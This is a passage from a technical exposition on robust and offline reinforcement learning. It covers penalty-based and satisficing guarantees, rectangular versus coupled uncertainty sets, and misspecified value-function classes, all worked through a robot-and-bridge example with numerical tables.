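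A larger radius raises the statistical term and leaves the mismatch term $\beta(\mu_{\text{true}},\mu)$ unchanged, even if the wider ball now contains $\mu_{\text{true}}$. This is because Ramani compares the policy with the best possible one, and extra caution can lower the return. The simulation lemma is more useful to a designer who wants a lower bound on the return rather than a small shortfall from the best policy, because widening the set until it reaches the truth brings $d$ to zero. According to Ramani, earlier work on finite problems showed that no method can in general push the error below the distance between the two sources without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the learner can explore the true system before it settles on a policy.

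### Charging for distance

In all of these results the designer chooses an edge, and the rate of decay beyond it is whatever the mathematics happens to give. Another approach is to drop the edge and let the adversary choose any environment at all, but charge it for moving away from the nominal model:

$$L_\lambda(\pi)=\min_P\big[V(\pi,P)+\lambda D(P,\hat P)\big].$$

The minimum is no larger than the value of the bracket at $P^*$, so

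$$V(\pi,P^*)\;\ge\;L_\lambda(\pi)-\lambda D(P^*,\hat P)$$

for every $P^*$. The argument is the same as for an uncertainty set, except that there is no longer any condition on where the truth lies.

If $D$ is the KL divergence between the outcome distributions, the minimum has a closed form, the entropic risk

$$L_\lambda(\pi)=-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big],$$

where $R$ is the return. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, and more of it when $\lambda$ is small. For the shortcut with $\hat p=0.01$ and $\lambda=5$, the expectation is $0.99e^{-0.2}+0.01e^{2}\approx0.884$, and the score is 0.614.

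| True $p$ | True value of the shortcut | Guaranteed value, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.20 | −1.20 | −1.53 |
| 1 | −10 | −22.4 |

The guarantee is nearly exact at $p=0.10$ because the adversary's best reply, given the penalty, is to set $p$ at about 0.084. Far from that point it is loose. With $\lambda=2$ the guarantee at $p=1$ would be −10.7, close to the true value, but the score would be −1.47 and the robot would avoid the bridge.

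With $\lambda=5$ the robot still crosses, because crossing scores 0.614 and the long road 0.6. If the bridge is wet, it does 0.70 worse than it would on the long road. The penalty form describes how the value can fall, but it avoids the bad choice only if $\lambda$ is below about 4.9, so $\lambda$ is as hard to set as a radius. The guaranteed value at the truth also depends on how far away the truth is, which the robot doesn't know.

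For longer tasks, the learner can apply the entropic risk at each step to the value of the next state. If the per-step KL divergence from the nominal model is at most $\kappa$, the deduction is at most $\lambda\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In the trap example with $\gamma=0.99$, suppose the per-step probability of the trap is 0.001 in the nominal model and 0.01 in the true environment. The true value is 50.3. With $\lambda=20$, the score is 60.9 and the deduction is 27.9, so the guaranteed value is 33. Starting from the nominal value of 91, the simulation lemma guarantees 1.9 and Lobel and Parr's version guarantees 43.9, so the penalty form doesn't always give the tightest bound. Its advantage is that the learner accounts for the decay when choosing its policy.

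If the nominal model assigns zero probability to the trap or the collapse, the penalty form fails for the same reason a KL ball does. If the data contain no failures, the entropic risk of the shortcut is 1, the best possible score, for every $\lambda$. The robot therefore crosses, even though the guaranteed value is minus infinity for any positive $p$.

### Targets instead of radii

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, choose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. The method they study, robust satisficing, comes from Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*. The designer names an acceptable expected loss $\tau$, and the learner finds the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

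$$\mathbb E_P[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\tau+k\,d(P,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every distribution }P.$$

The true loss is then at most $\tau$ plus $k$ times the distance to the truth. Li and colleagues show that $k$ never needs to exceed the most the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. Their bounds increase by a finite multiple of the distance between the two sources if the samples come from a shifted source.

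For the robot, we turn losses into returns and place "home" and "collapse" 1 apart, so that the distance between two environments is the difference in $p$. With a target of 0.6, the long road has $k=0$ and the robot takes it. With a target of 0.7, the long road falls short. The shortcut reaches the target with $k\approx10.8$, but a random mixture that crosses with probability 0.345 averages exactly 0.7 under the nominal model, with $k$ only about 3.8.

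| True $p$ | Always the shortcut | Shortcut 34.5% of the time | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | −1.20 | −0.02 | 0.60 |

The guarantee now survives a clean record ($\hat p=0$). With the same target, the robot crosses a quarter of the time and its return is at least $0.7-2.75p$. As with a Wasserstein ball, these figures depend on the distances the designer assigns between outcomes, and the method still cannot account for a hazard missing from the list of outcomes.

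*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to sequential decisions. It describes a policy by its discounted visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. In a consistent plan, the visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow into it. When the environment changes, the counts no longer satisfy this equation. The method limits the excess at state $s$ to at most $k_s$ times the distance $\ell(P,\hat P)$ from the nominal model, for every environment $P$, and minimises a weighted sum of the $k_s$. The plan's counts must also give a total reward of at least $\tau$.

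This limits the bookkeeping error and not the return itself, but some algebra connects the two. Each unit of excess visits at $s$ inflates the apparent return by the value of starting from $s$. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$V(\pi,P^*)\;\ge\;\tau-\frac{\ell(P^*,\hat P)}{1-\gamma}\sum_s k_s.$$

The guarantee falls more steeply with distance from the set when the horizon is long, just as the error bound in the simulation lemma grows with the horizon. Here, however, the learner has chosen the policy to keep $\sum_s k_s$ small, which the lemma does not assume.

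Ruan and colleagues contrast this with robust optimisation over a fixed set, which does not limit the violation once the true environment is outside the set. In exchange, their policy may allow some violation in environments that a fixed set would have covered fully. Setting the target $\tau$ to the best return under the nominal model recovers the ordinary non-robust policy, and a higher target has no solution. In their experiments, the policies met targets much higher than the worst-case returns that robust MDPs could guarantee, and did about as well as other methods on average and in the lower percentiles.

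A later paper, *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023), combines satisficing with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which trial to run next when trials are limited. Its guarantee on accumulated shortfall again requires a limit on the size of the distribution shift.

In globalized robust optimisation, the designer chooses a core set where the guarantee holds in full and lets the guarantee weaken in proportion to the distance outside it. Suppose the robot's core set is $[0,0.03]$ and the guarantee may weaken by 11 per unit of $p$ beyond it. The shortcut's score stays at 0.67, because its value falls at that same rate. If the designer allows a decline of at most 10.9 per unit, the score drops to 0.573 and the robot takes the long road.

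Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples*, measure distance between outcomes instead of between probabilities. They fit a core set of outcomes to the data, place it inside a larger space of possible outcomes, and control caution through the expected distance from the core. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization with multi core sets* (2024) uses several cores for data with several clusters, and reports better results than other models on a stock-ordering problem with clustered demand. The larger space must contain every outcome that can occur, so the condition that the truth lie inside is weaker but still applies.

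### What experiments measure

Li and colleagues tested robust satisficing on problems where the samples and the evaluation data came from different distributions. Its advantage over minimising the average loss on the sample grew with the shift, and its results were less sensitive to tuning than those of optimisation over a fixed set.

Tests on simulated robots give a more detailed picture of robust training, but only within the training range. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) built 19 control tasks from six environments in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with one to three uncertain physical parameters, such as the mass of a pole. Their method, M2TD3, trains a policy against the worst parameter values in a range. The main comparison method, domain randomisation, trains on values drawn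 at random from the same range. The team ran each policy 30 times at each of ten equally spaced values per parameter, took the lowest average, and repeated the procedure over ten training runs.

M2TD3 had the better worst-case score on 13 of the 19 tasks. On a pendulum task with an uncertain pole mass, its worst-case score was 822, against 318 for domain randomisation, although their average scores over the range of masses were close (966 and 932).

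All of the test values lay inside the training range, so these scores don't directly measure how performance falls outside it. They do show the effect of widening the range. On a one-legged hopping robot, M2TD3's worst-case score was about 2,880 for a narrow range of the uncertain parameter and 621 for a wide one, while its average fell only from about 2,960 to 2,680. On the narrow range, domain randomisation did better even in the worst case, scoring 3,420. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training is harder to optimise and helps less when performance hardly varies over the range.

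A range that is too narrow can also make pessimism useless. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that a policy optimised only for the nominal model can do as badly in its worst case as a policy that acts at random. The robot with a radius of 0.02 makes the same choice as a robot with no uncertainty set, so pessimism doesn't improve its result on the wet bridge.

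## What does the rectangularity assumption buy, and what does it cost?

The robot has a single unknown number, so it can find the worst environment in its set with one line of arithmetic. A learner with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 unknown distributions, and if its set links them, the worst choice for one depends on the choices for all the others. Rectangularity removes these dependencies. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023), most papers on robust MDPs assume rectangularity, although the sets that make the best use of limited data often violate it.

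### Worst cases one step at a time

An uncertainty set is state-action rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions and every combination of members is allowed. It is state-rectangular if each state has one set $\mathcal U_s$, and each member of that set specifies the next-state distributions for all actions in the state. In both cases, the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states.

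This lets the learner compute the worst case one step at a time. It starts from any guess $v(s')$ at the worst-case value of each state. For a state-action rectangular set it then repeats the update

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

where the minimum is over a single distribution. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 sweeps. The result is the exact worst-case value because the separate minimisers, put together, form an environment that belongs to the set. Grand-Clément describes the adversary as solving an MDP of its own, in which its actions are the distributions it can pick.

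With a state-rectangular set, the learner picks a probability for each action, and the adversary then chooses the transition probabilities for all actions in that state together. Suppose two bridges leave the same fork, both lead home, and their collapse probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to at most 0.10. A robot that commits to one bridge may face a collapse probability of 0.10, which gives a score of −0.10. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its collapse probability is $(p_1+p_2)/2$, which is at most 0.05, so its worst-case score is 0.45. In a state-action rectangular set, both probabilities could be 0.10 at once, and tossing a coin would not improve the worst-case score.

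State-rectangularity guarantees that a memoryless policy is optimal only if the set is also convex. Grand-Clément gives a counterexample with two environments. In one, the left turn at a fork leads to a reward of 1 and the right turn to no reward, and in the other the turns are swapped. The agent keeps returning to the fork. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing a turn at random on every visit gives an expected discounted return of 2.37, while choosing at random once and then always taking the rewarded turn gives 4.29. Making the set convex adds an environment in which each turn leads to the reward with probability 1/2, so memory doesn't help there. The one-step method computes 2.37 with or without this environment, so it ignores what the agent could learn along the way.

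### Two bridges that share a cause

Now put the two bridges in a row, so that the shortcut crosses both. Suppose the builders used one batch of faulty bolts, divided between the bridges in unknown proportions, and the size of the batch limits the sum of the collapse probabilities to $p_1+p_2\le0.10$. The probability that the robot fails to get across is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=p_1+p_2-p_1p_2.$$

This is at most 0.10, which happens when all the faulty bolts are in one bridge.

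The robot now faces the two bridges in different states, so neither kind of rectangular set can express a limit on the sum of the two probabilities. The smallest rectangular set that contains the true one is a square, in which each probability ranges from 0 to 0.10 regardless of the other. At its worst corner both are 0.10, and the crossing fails with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The one-step method ends up at this corner because it works backwards, setting the second bridge's probability to 0.10 and then the first's, without tracking that the adversary has already reached the limit. Without discounting, the shortcut scores −1.09 instead of −0.10.

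The gap between the rectangular worst case and the shared-allowance worst case grows with the length of the task. If ten bridges share a failure allowance of 0.10, the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.10. The rectangular figure is 0.65 because it applies the full allowance to every bridge.

With an allowance of 0.10, the robot takes the long road under either set. With an allowance of 0.03, the shortcut scores 0.67 in the coupled set and 0.35 in the square, so a robot that uses the square rejects a shortcut that is sure to be worth more than the long road.

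The square contains every environment in the coupled set, so if the true environment was in the coupled set, the guarantee still holds. Enlarging a set to make it rectangular therefore errs towards caution, but it can reduce performance. Li and colleagues note that value iteration on a non-rectangular set solves the problem for its rectangular enlargement, and that the resulting policy can do poorly on new data.

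### Why the general problem is hard

Solving the problem with the coupled set unchanged can take a great deal of computation. Grand-Clément presents a proof that even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof encodes the question of whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The nodes are the states, the agent has no choices to make, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The adversary can move the agent only along existing links, and the probabilities of arriving at each node must sum to 1 over all the nodes the agent could come from, so the adversary cannot choose the transitions from each state independently.

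Under it, the average time between visits to the start is at most the number of nodes. The adversary can make every return take exactly that long only if the round trip exists, so the worst-case value can be used to determine whether the network has one.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that, unless all of those problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The best we can realistically hope for is a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so each additional correct digit multiplies the running time.

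Grand-Clément considers the worst case over the set's convex hull (the set together with all weighted averages of its members), and proves that the one-step method finds the best value any policy can guarantee there, for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor, exactly when the hull is state-rectangular. A convex set is its own hull, but over a set that isn't convex, a policy with memory may guarantee more than it can over the hull, as it did at the fork. The proof uses an equivalent condition, which is that for any numbers attached to the transitions, a single environment in the set must be the worst one in every state at once. The bridges don't meet this condition, because the worst environment for the first bridge has $p_1=0.10$ and $p_2=0$, and the worst for the second has $p_1=0$ and $p_2=0.10$.

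Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex uncertainty set, a policy that is best from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is state-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull has to be state-action rectangular. A weaker condition can suffice only if the designer restricts the rewards.

### Replanning on the way

Without rectangularity, the best plan can depend on where the agent started, which matters because many agents replan as they go. Li and colleagues describe such problems as not time-consistent.

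Suppose the two bridges have an allowance of 0.03, and a side road between them leads home for a reward of 0.7. At the start, crossing both bridges has a worst-case value of 0.67, which is higher than the long road's 0.6, so the robot heads for the bridges. After the first bridge, it recalculates the worst case. All the faulty bolts might be in the second bridge, so crossing it has a worst-case value of 0.67, and the robot takes the side road instead. But if the faulty bolts were in the first bridge, the average reward for this whole route is $0.97\times0.7-0.03\times10\approx0.38$.

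The true environment was in the set, but the robot still did worse than both its original score and the long road. It has to stick to its original plan to keep the guarantee. A robot that uses the square foresees the detour, scores it at 0.38 from the start, and takes the long road.

### Where caution turns into risk

The danger is that designers may overcorrect for the extra caution. With the allowance of 0.10, the shortcut scores −1.09 under the square. A designer who knows that rectangular sets exaggerate the risk might shrink the range for each bridge until the robot chooses to cross, which happens at about 0.018 per bridge, where the shortcut scores 0.61. But the smaller square leaves out the environment in which one bridge has all the faulty bolts, and crossing there scores −0.10.

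The robot was right to refuse the shortcut, which would have scored −0.10 even with the coupling intact. The designer sees only −1.09 and can't tell from it how much comes from the enlargement and how much from real danger.

A more careful designer might pick a range of about 0.051 per bridge, so that the square and the coupled set both give the correct score of −0.10 for crossing both bridges. But a trip that needs only the first bridge then scores 0.44, while its true value can be as low as −0.10. A set adjusted to one policy does not protect another, and reusing a set built around a single value function had the same problem.

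A designer can also exclude the true environment from the uncertainty set by wrongly assuming that risks are independent. Suppose the robot hangs from two safety cables and falls only if both snap, and each snaps with probability at most 0.10. If the model treats the cables as independent, the probability of a fall is at most 0.01 and the crossing has a worst-case value of 0.89. But if one frost can weaken both cables, they may snap together with probability 0.10, which lowers the value to −0.10. In the faulty-bolts example, the true environment was safer than the rectangular set suggested, but here a fall can be ten times as likely as the model allows.

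### Factors shared between states

Several kinds of set keep some coupling and still allow fast computation. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each next-state distribution as a mixture of $r$ shared distributions, called factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i.$$

The weights $u_{s,a}(i)$ are fixed and known. The adversary picks each factor $w_i$ independently from that factor's own set, an assumption called r-rectangularity. Changing a factor affects every state that uses it. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that their robust policy earned more than the one from a state-rectangular set in the worst case, under the nominal model and in empirical tests.

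The coupling itself probably explains little of this gain. Rewards in their model depend only on the current state and action, and Grand-Clément's 2026 notes show that in this case every memoryless policy has the same worst case over a factor set as over its state-action rectangular enlargement. For each factor, the distribution that leads to the least valuable next states is the worst one in every state that uses the factor, so having to use the same distribution in all of them doesn't limit the harm the adversary can do. The gain over the state-rectangular set must then come from the two sets containing different environments.

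For the same reason, no factor set can represent the limit on the bolts. If we assign the rewards to the states "home" and "collapse", the coupled set and its enlargement still give different scores, which could not happen with a factor set.

If rewards depend on the next state, the equivalence no longer holds. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. An optimal policy may also need memory, since the agent can learn about the shared factor from early transitions.

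The factor assumption can be dangerous when states don't share a factor. Suppose a designer assumes that both bridges have the same collapse probability and pools 1,000 records. The first bridge, with a true rate of 0.01, supplies 900 of them, and the second, with a true rate of 0.10, supplies 100. The pooled rate is about 0.019, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.027. At that limit, a trip over the second bridge alone scores 0.70, so the robot goes, although the trip's true value is −0.10. With a separate set for each bridge, the second bridge's 100 records would give a limit of about 0.16 and keep the robot on the long road.

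### Limits on how often the adversary deviates

Counting the adversary's departures from a nominal model can also stop it from using its allowance twice. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the designer supplies a nominal model and a rectangular set around it, and the adversary may depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times along any path. The learner adds the number of departures so far to the state. At each step, the adversary either follows the nominal model or uses up one departure, so the one-step method works again on the enlarged set of states. For two bridges with a nominal collapse probability of zero, a range up to 0.10 and $k=1$, the shortcut scores −0.10, as in the coupled set.

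This assumes that faults are rare. If the range goes up to 0.03 and both bridges are at that limit, a robot with $k=1$ scores the shortcut at 0.67 and crosses, but the true average is 0.35. Read literally, the model also counts every small error as a departure. If the nominal model is estimated from data, a long path is therefore likely to use up the $k$ departures early, even if nothing unusual has happened.

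The agent also has to know how many departures have occurred. Grand-Clément questions how it could, since it normally sees only the next state. It can detect a departure if it lands in a state the nominal model rules out, but when a bridge holds, it can hardly tell whether the collapse probability was 0 or 0.03. In the example with the side road, a robot that knows the bad bridge is behind it can safely cross the second one. A robot that wrongly thinks the bad bridge is still ahead takes the side road, and its guarantee drops from 0.67 to 0.38.

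This approach generalises to k-rectangular sets. Knowing the transition probabilities in some states can restrict what is possible in the rest, and a set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different restricted sets can result. State-rectangular sets have $k=1$, and sets that allow at most $K$ departures have $k=K+1$. Instead of counting departures, the learner tracks which restricted set applies, so it needs at most $k$ times as many states.

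The limit on the bolts does not qualify for any finite $k$, because every value of $p_1$ leaves a different range for $p_2$. If the designer allows only whole percentages, $k$ is 11, and the set still includes the worst environment for crossing both. Grand-Clément adds that the agent must see the actual transition probabilities after each step, and that the method is for tasks with a fixed number of steps in which no state comes up twice. For some sets, $k$ is also too large to be practical.

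### Searching a general set

The remaining option is to accept a general set and search it. One statistical reason to do this, as Li and colleagues point out, is that as data accumulate, the smallest confidence sets for the transition probabilities are ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners where every estimate is off by its maximum in the harmful direction, and the worst case in a rectangular set is usually at such a corner.

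Their first algorithm moves the adversary step by step towards environments that are worse for the policy, adding random noise so that it doesn't get stuck. It finds the true worst case, but slowly. A faster algorithm without noise finds it approximately, with an error bound that grows with the set's distance from rectangularity. A third algorithm chooses a policy by alternating between improving the policy and updating the adversary. It needs at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. It searches only among memoryless policies, although a policy with memory may do better on a non-rectangular set.

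These methods carry a risk that rectangular ones do not. If the adversary stops before finding the worst environment, the score is too high and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's value.

This can happen with the two bridges. Suppose a search without noise starts from equal collapse probabilities and raises both together until it reaches the allowance of 0.10, at $p_1=p_2=0.05$. The crossing then fails with probability 0.0975. Shifting a little risk from one bridge to the other barely changes this at first, so the search stops and returns a value of −0.07. The worst environments put all the risk in one bridge and give −0.10. The gap is small here, but the policy's value can fall below the reported minimum even when the true environment is inside the set. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to subtract a bound on the search error from the score.

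## What if the value functions or models considered in offline learning are all wrong?

So far the learner has held an explicit set of environments, but many offline learners don't. They fit a value function to the records, choosing it from a fixed family called a function class, such as all straight lines in some feature of the state or all functions a given neural network can represent. If the class doesn't contain the right function, the guarantee can fail even with plentiful records from the exact environment where the policy will run.

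Suppose the risk on the bridge depends on the robot's load. The collapse probability is 0.01 when the robot is empty or half full and 0.10 when it is full, so crossing is worth 0.89 in the first two cases and −0.10 in the third. The robot knows its load, and the records list it for every crossing. The robot was empty in 49% of the recorded crossings, half full in 49% and full in 2%. Its function class contains only straight lines in the load (counted as 0, 1 or 2), and no straight line passes through all three values.

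### Where pessimistic value iteration needs a correct class

Pessimistic value iteration is the backward algorithm of Jin and colleagues that subtracts a penalty at every step. At step $h$ it has to estimate the Bellman update of $\hat V_{h+1}$, the cautious value function for the next step:

$$(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big].$$

Regression on the offline data gives an estimate of the Bellman update $\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Subtracting the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ and truncating the result gives the pessimistic estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. Let $\iota_h=\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}-\hat Q_h$ be the amount by which $\hat Q_h$ falls below the true update.

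The proof starts from an identity that holds for any learner of this kind. The shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ against the best policy $\pi^*$ is

$$-\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]\;+\;(\text{a term for imperfect optimisation}).$$

The last term is never positive, because the algorithm always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. If the penalty is a valid error bar, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, so the first sum can't add to the shortfall, and

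$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;2\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)].$$

This is an attractive bound, since it depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path.

Nothing up to this point involves a function class. The class matters when Jin and colleagues have to produce a penalty that really covers the error. They do it for linear MDPs, in which a known vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ determines both the expected reward, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s')$. For any function $V$ at all,

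$$(\mathbb B_hV)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\Big),$$

which is again linear in the features. This is Bellman completeness in a strong form, and the guarantee depends on it. Whatever $\hat V_{h+1}$ the algorithm has produced, the regression at step $h$ has a correct answer inside the class. Apart from a small effect of regularisation, the only error left is noise, and the penalty

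$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

covers it with high probability for a suitable constant $\beta$. The sum runs over the recorded feature vectors at step $h$, so the penalty is large when few of them point in the direction of $\phi(s,a)$.

### The penalty shrinks and the bias stays

Now let the correct update be $\phi\cdot w+b$, where $b$ is a remainder of size at most $\varepsilon$ that no linear function can represent. The regression estimate picks up an extra error of $\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_i\phi_ib_i$. With $n$ records this can be as large as about

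$$\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}.$$

The second square root falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, as long as the new records resemble the old ones, so the product doesn't fall. The penalty contains the same square root without the factor $\sqrt n$, so it goes to zero.

For the robot, the least-squares prediction at full load tends to 0.72 as $n$ grows. The textbook penalty of 1.96 standard errors is about $6.8/\sqrt n$ here. With this penalty, the score for crossing with a full load changes with $n$ as follows.

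| Records | Full-load collapses to expect in them | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The true value is −0.10 throughout. From about 3,000 records the score passes 0.6, and the fully loaded robot leaves the long road for the bridge. More data also led the robot onto a dangerous bridge in the dry-weather example, but those records held no information about wet crossings. Here the records do contain the needed information. A million of them include 20,000 crossings with a full load, one in ten of which ended in a collapse, and a plain average of those crossings gives −0.10 almost exactly. The penalty depends only on how precisely the records determine the best-fitting line, so with a million records it is very small. A larger $\beta$, such as the one in the theory,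 delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it.

A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can repair the penalty by adding $\varepsilon\big(1+\sqrt{n\,\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}\big)$ to it. The line with the smallest worst-case error is off by about 0.25 at each load, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. This adds 0.97 to the penalty at full load and lowers the score to about −0.25, a valid lower bound. But the repaired score is also only about 0.33 for an empty robot and 0.25 for a half-full one, so the robot takes the long road with every load and gives up 0.29 on each light trip. The designer has to supply this allowance, like the radius $R$ that Wang, Sun and Zou add for a change of environment, and it doesn't shrink with data.

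### Two assumptions with different jobs

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a set of candidate value functions instead of a penalty, like the method that Jiang and Xie describe. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman update of a candidate $f$ is

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ averages $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. The true value function $Q^\pi$ is the only function that equals its own update, so the learner keeps the candidates that nearly do. It can't see $\mathcal T^\pi f$, only noisy samples $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, so it measures

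$$\mathcal L(f',f)=\frac1n\sum\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal E(f)=\mathcal L(f,f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f',f).$$

The loss $\mathcal L(f,f)$ is large for every candidate $f$ if the next state is very random. Subtracting the loss of the best-fitting member of the class $\mathcal F$, which gives $\mathcal E(f)$, is meant to remove that noise. The learner keeps every $f$ whose $\mathcal E(f)$ is below a threshold and scores $\pi$ by the lowest value that any of them gives it at the starting state.

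Their proof has three steps.

1. The true value function of every policy passes the test, so every score is a valid lower bound, and the true value of any rival $\pi$ is at most the highest value that $\pi$'s surviving candidates give it. This step uses realizability, for every policy the learner might consider and not only for the best one.
2. The usual bound on the shortfall against $\pi$ then becomes the gap between the highest and lowest surviving values for $\pi$.
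3. That gap is at most a sum of Bellman errors along $\pi$'s path. The learner knows only that the estimated errors are small, and this step needs completeness to conclude that the real ones are.

Completeness matters because, if no member of $\mathcal F$ equals $\mathcal T^\pi f$, the subtraction removes part of the real error along with the noise, and a bad candidate can look consistent.

Suppose a bridge has two halves. The first half always holds and the second collapses with probability 0.01, so crossing is worth 0.89 from either half, ignoring discounting. Of the recorded transitions, 60% come from the first half and 40% from the second. The class contains two value functions. Candidate A correctly assigns 0.89 to both halves, and candidate B assigns −0.10 to both.

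The Bellman update of B is −0.10 for the first half, because B's value at the midpoint is −0.10, and 0.89 for the second, where the records contain the true outcome. B differs from this update only in the second half, so its mean squared error is $0.4\times0.99^2\approx0.39$. Candidate A differs from it in the first half, with an error of 0.59. B is therefore the best fit in the class, so subtracting the best fit's error from B's leaves zero, and B is not ruled out however many records there are. The robot scores the crossing at −0.10, takes the long road and loses 0.29.

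Adding a third wrong function, C, fixes this. C gives −0.10 for the first half and 0.89 for the second, which is exactly the update of B. The subtraction now removes nothing, so B's estimated error becomes 0.39 and B drops out. C drops out too, because its update is A. Only A remains, and the robot crosses. Enlarging a class can never take it further from the true value function, but it can make it less complete. The class with A alone is complete, adding B makes it incomplete, and adding C makes it complete again.

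The lack of completeness made the robot too cautious, but the score was still a valid lower bound. With realizability and a sound threshold, the true value function always stays among the candidates. The learner then fails as Jiang and Xie describe, by underestimating a policy it could have followed. If realizability fails, the score can exceed the true value, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

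Pessimistic value iteration doesn't separate the two assumptions this way, because it runs its regressions on $\hat V_{h+1}$, a cautious function that need not be the value function of any policy. The regressions can therefore be unsound even if the class contains every policy's value function. If completeness fails, the penalty may not cover the error, and the score can be too high.

### How much survives approximate assumptions

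Neither assumption has to hold exactly. Xie and colleagues let the class miss the true value functions by a mean squared error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, and miss the Bellman updates by $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$. If the data cover the best policy, the shortfall is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\frac{\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F})}}{1-\gamma},$$

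where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and $C$ measures coverage. More exactly, $C$ limits how much larger a candidate's mean squared Bellman error can be along the best policy's path than in the data. The first term vanishes as $n$ grows and the second stays.

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and both errors at 0.0025 (a typical miss of 0.05), the second term, ignoring the constant, is 0.7 out of a maximum return of 10 if $C=1$, and 5 if $C=50$. Poor coverage therefore increases the loss from a wrong class as well as the sampling error. The policy that collected the data has a coverage factor of 1, so the learner's possible shortfall against it stays near 0.7 here, even if the data cover the best policy badly.

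The threshold in the test has to know about the error as well. Xie and colleagues set it to

$$\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

and acknowledge that this requires knowing $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. A learner that assumes realizability sets the second part to zero. Its threshold then shrinks towards zero, and in the end only the best-fitting wrong functions survive. Their values for a policy may agree closely, which looks like certainty.

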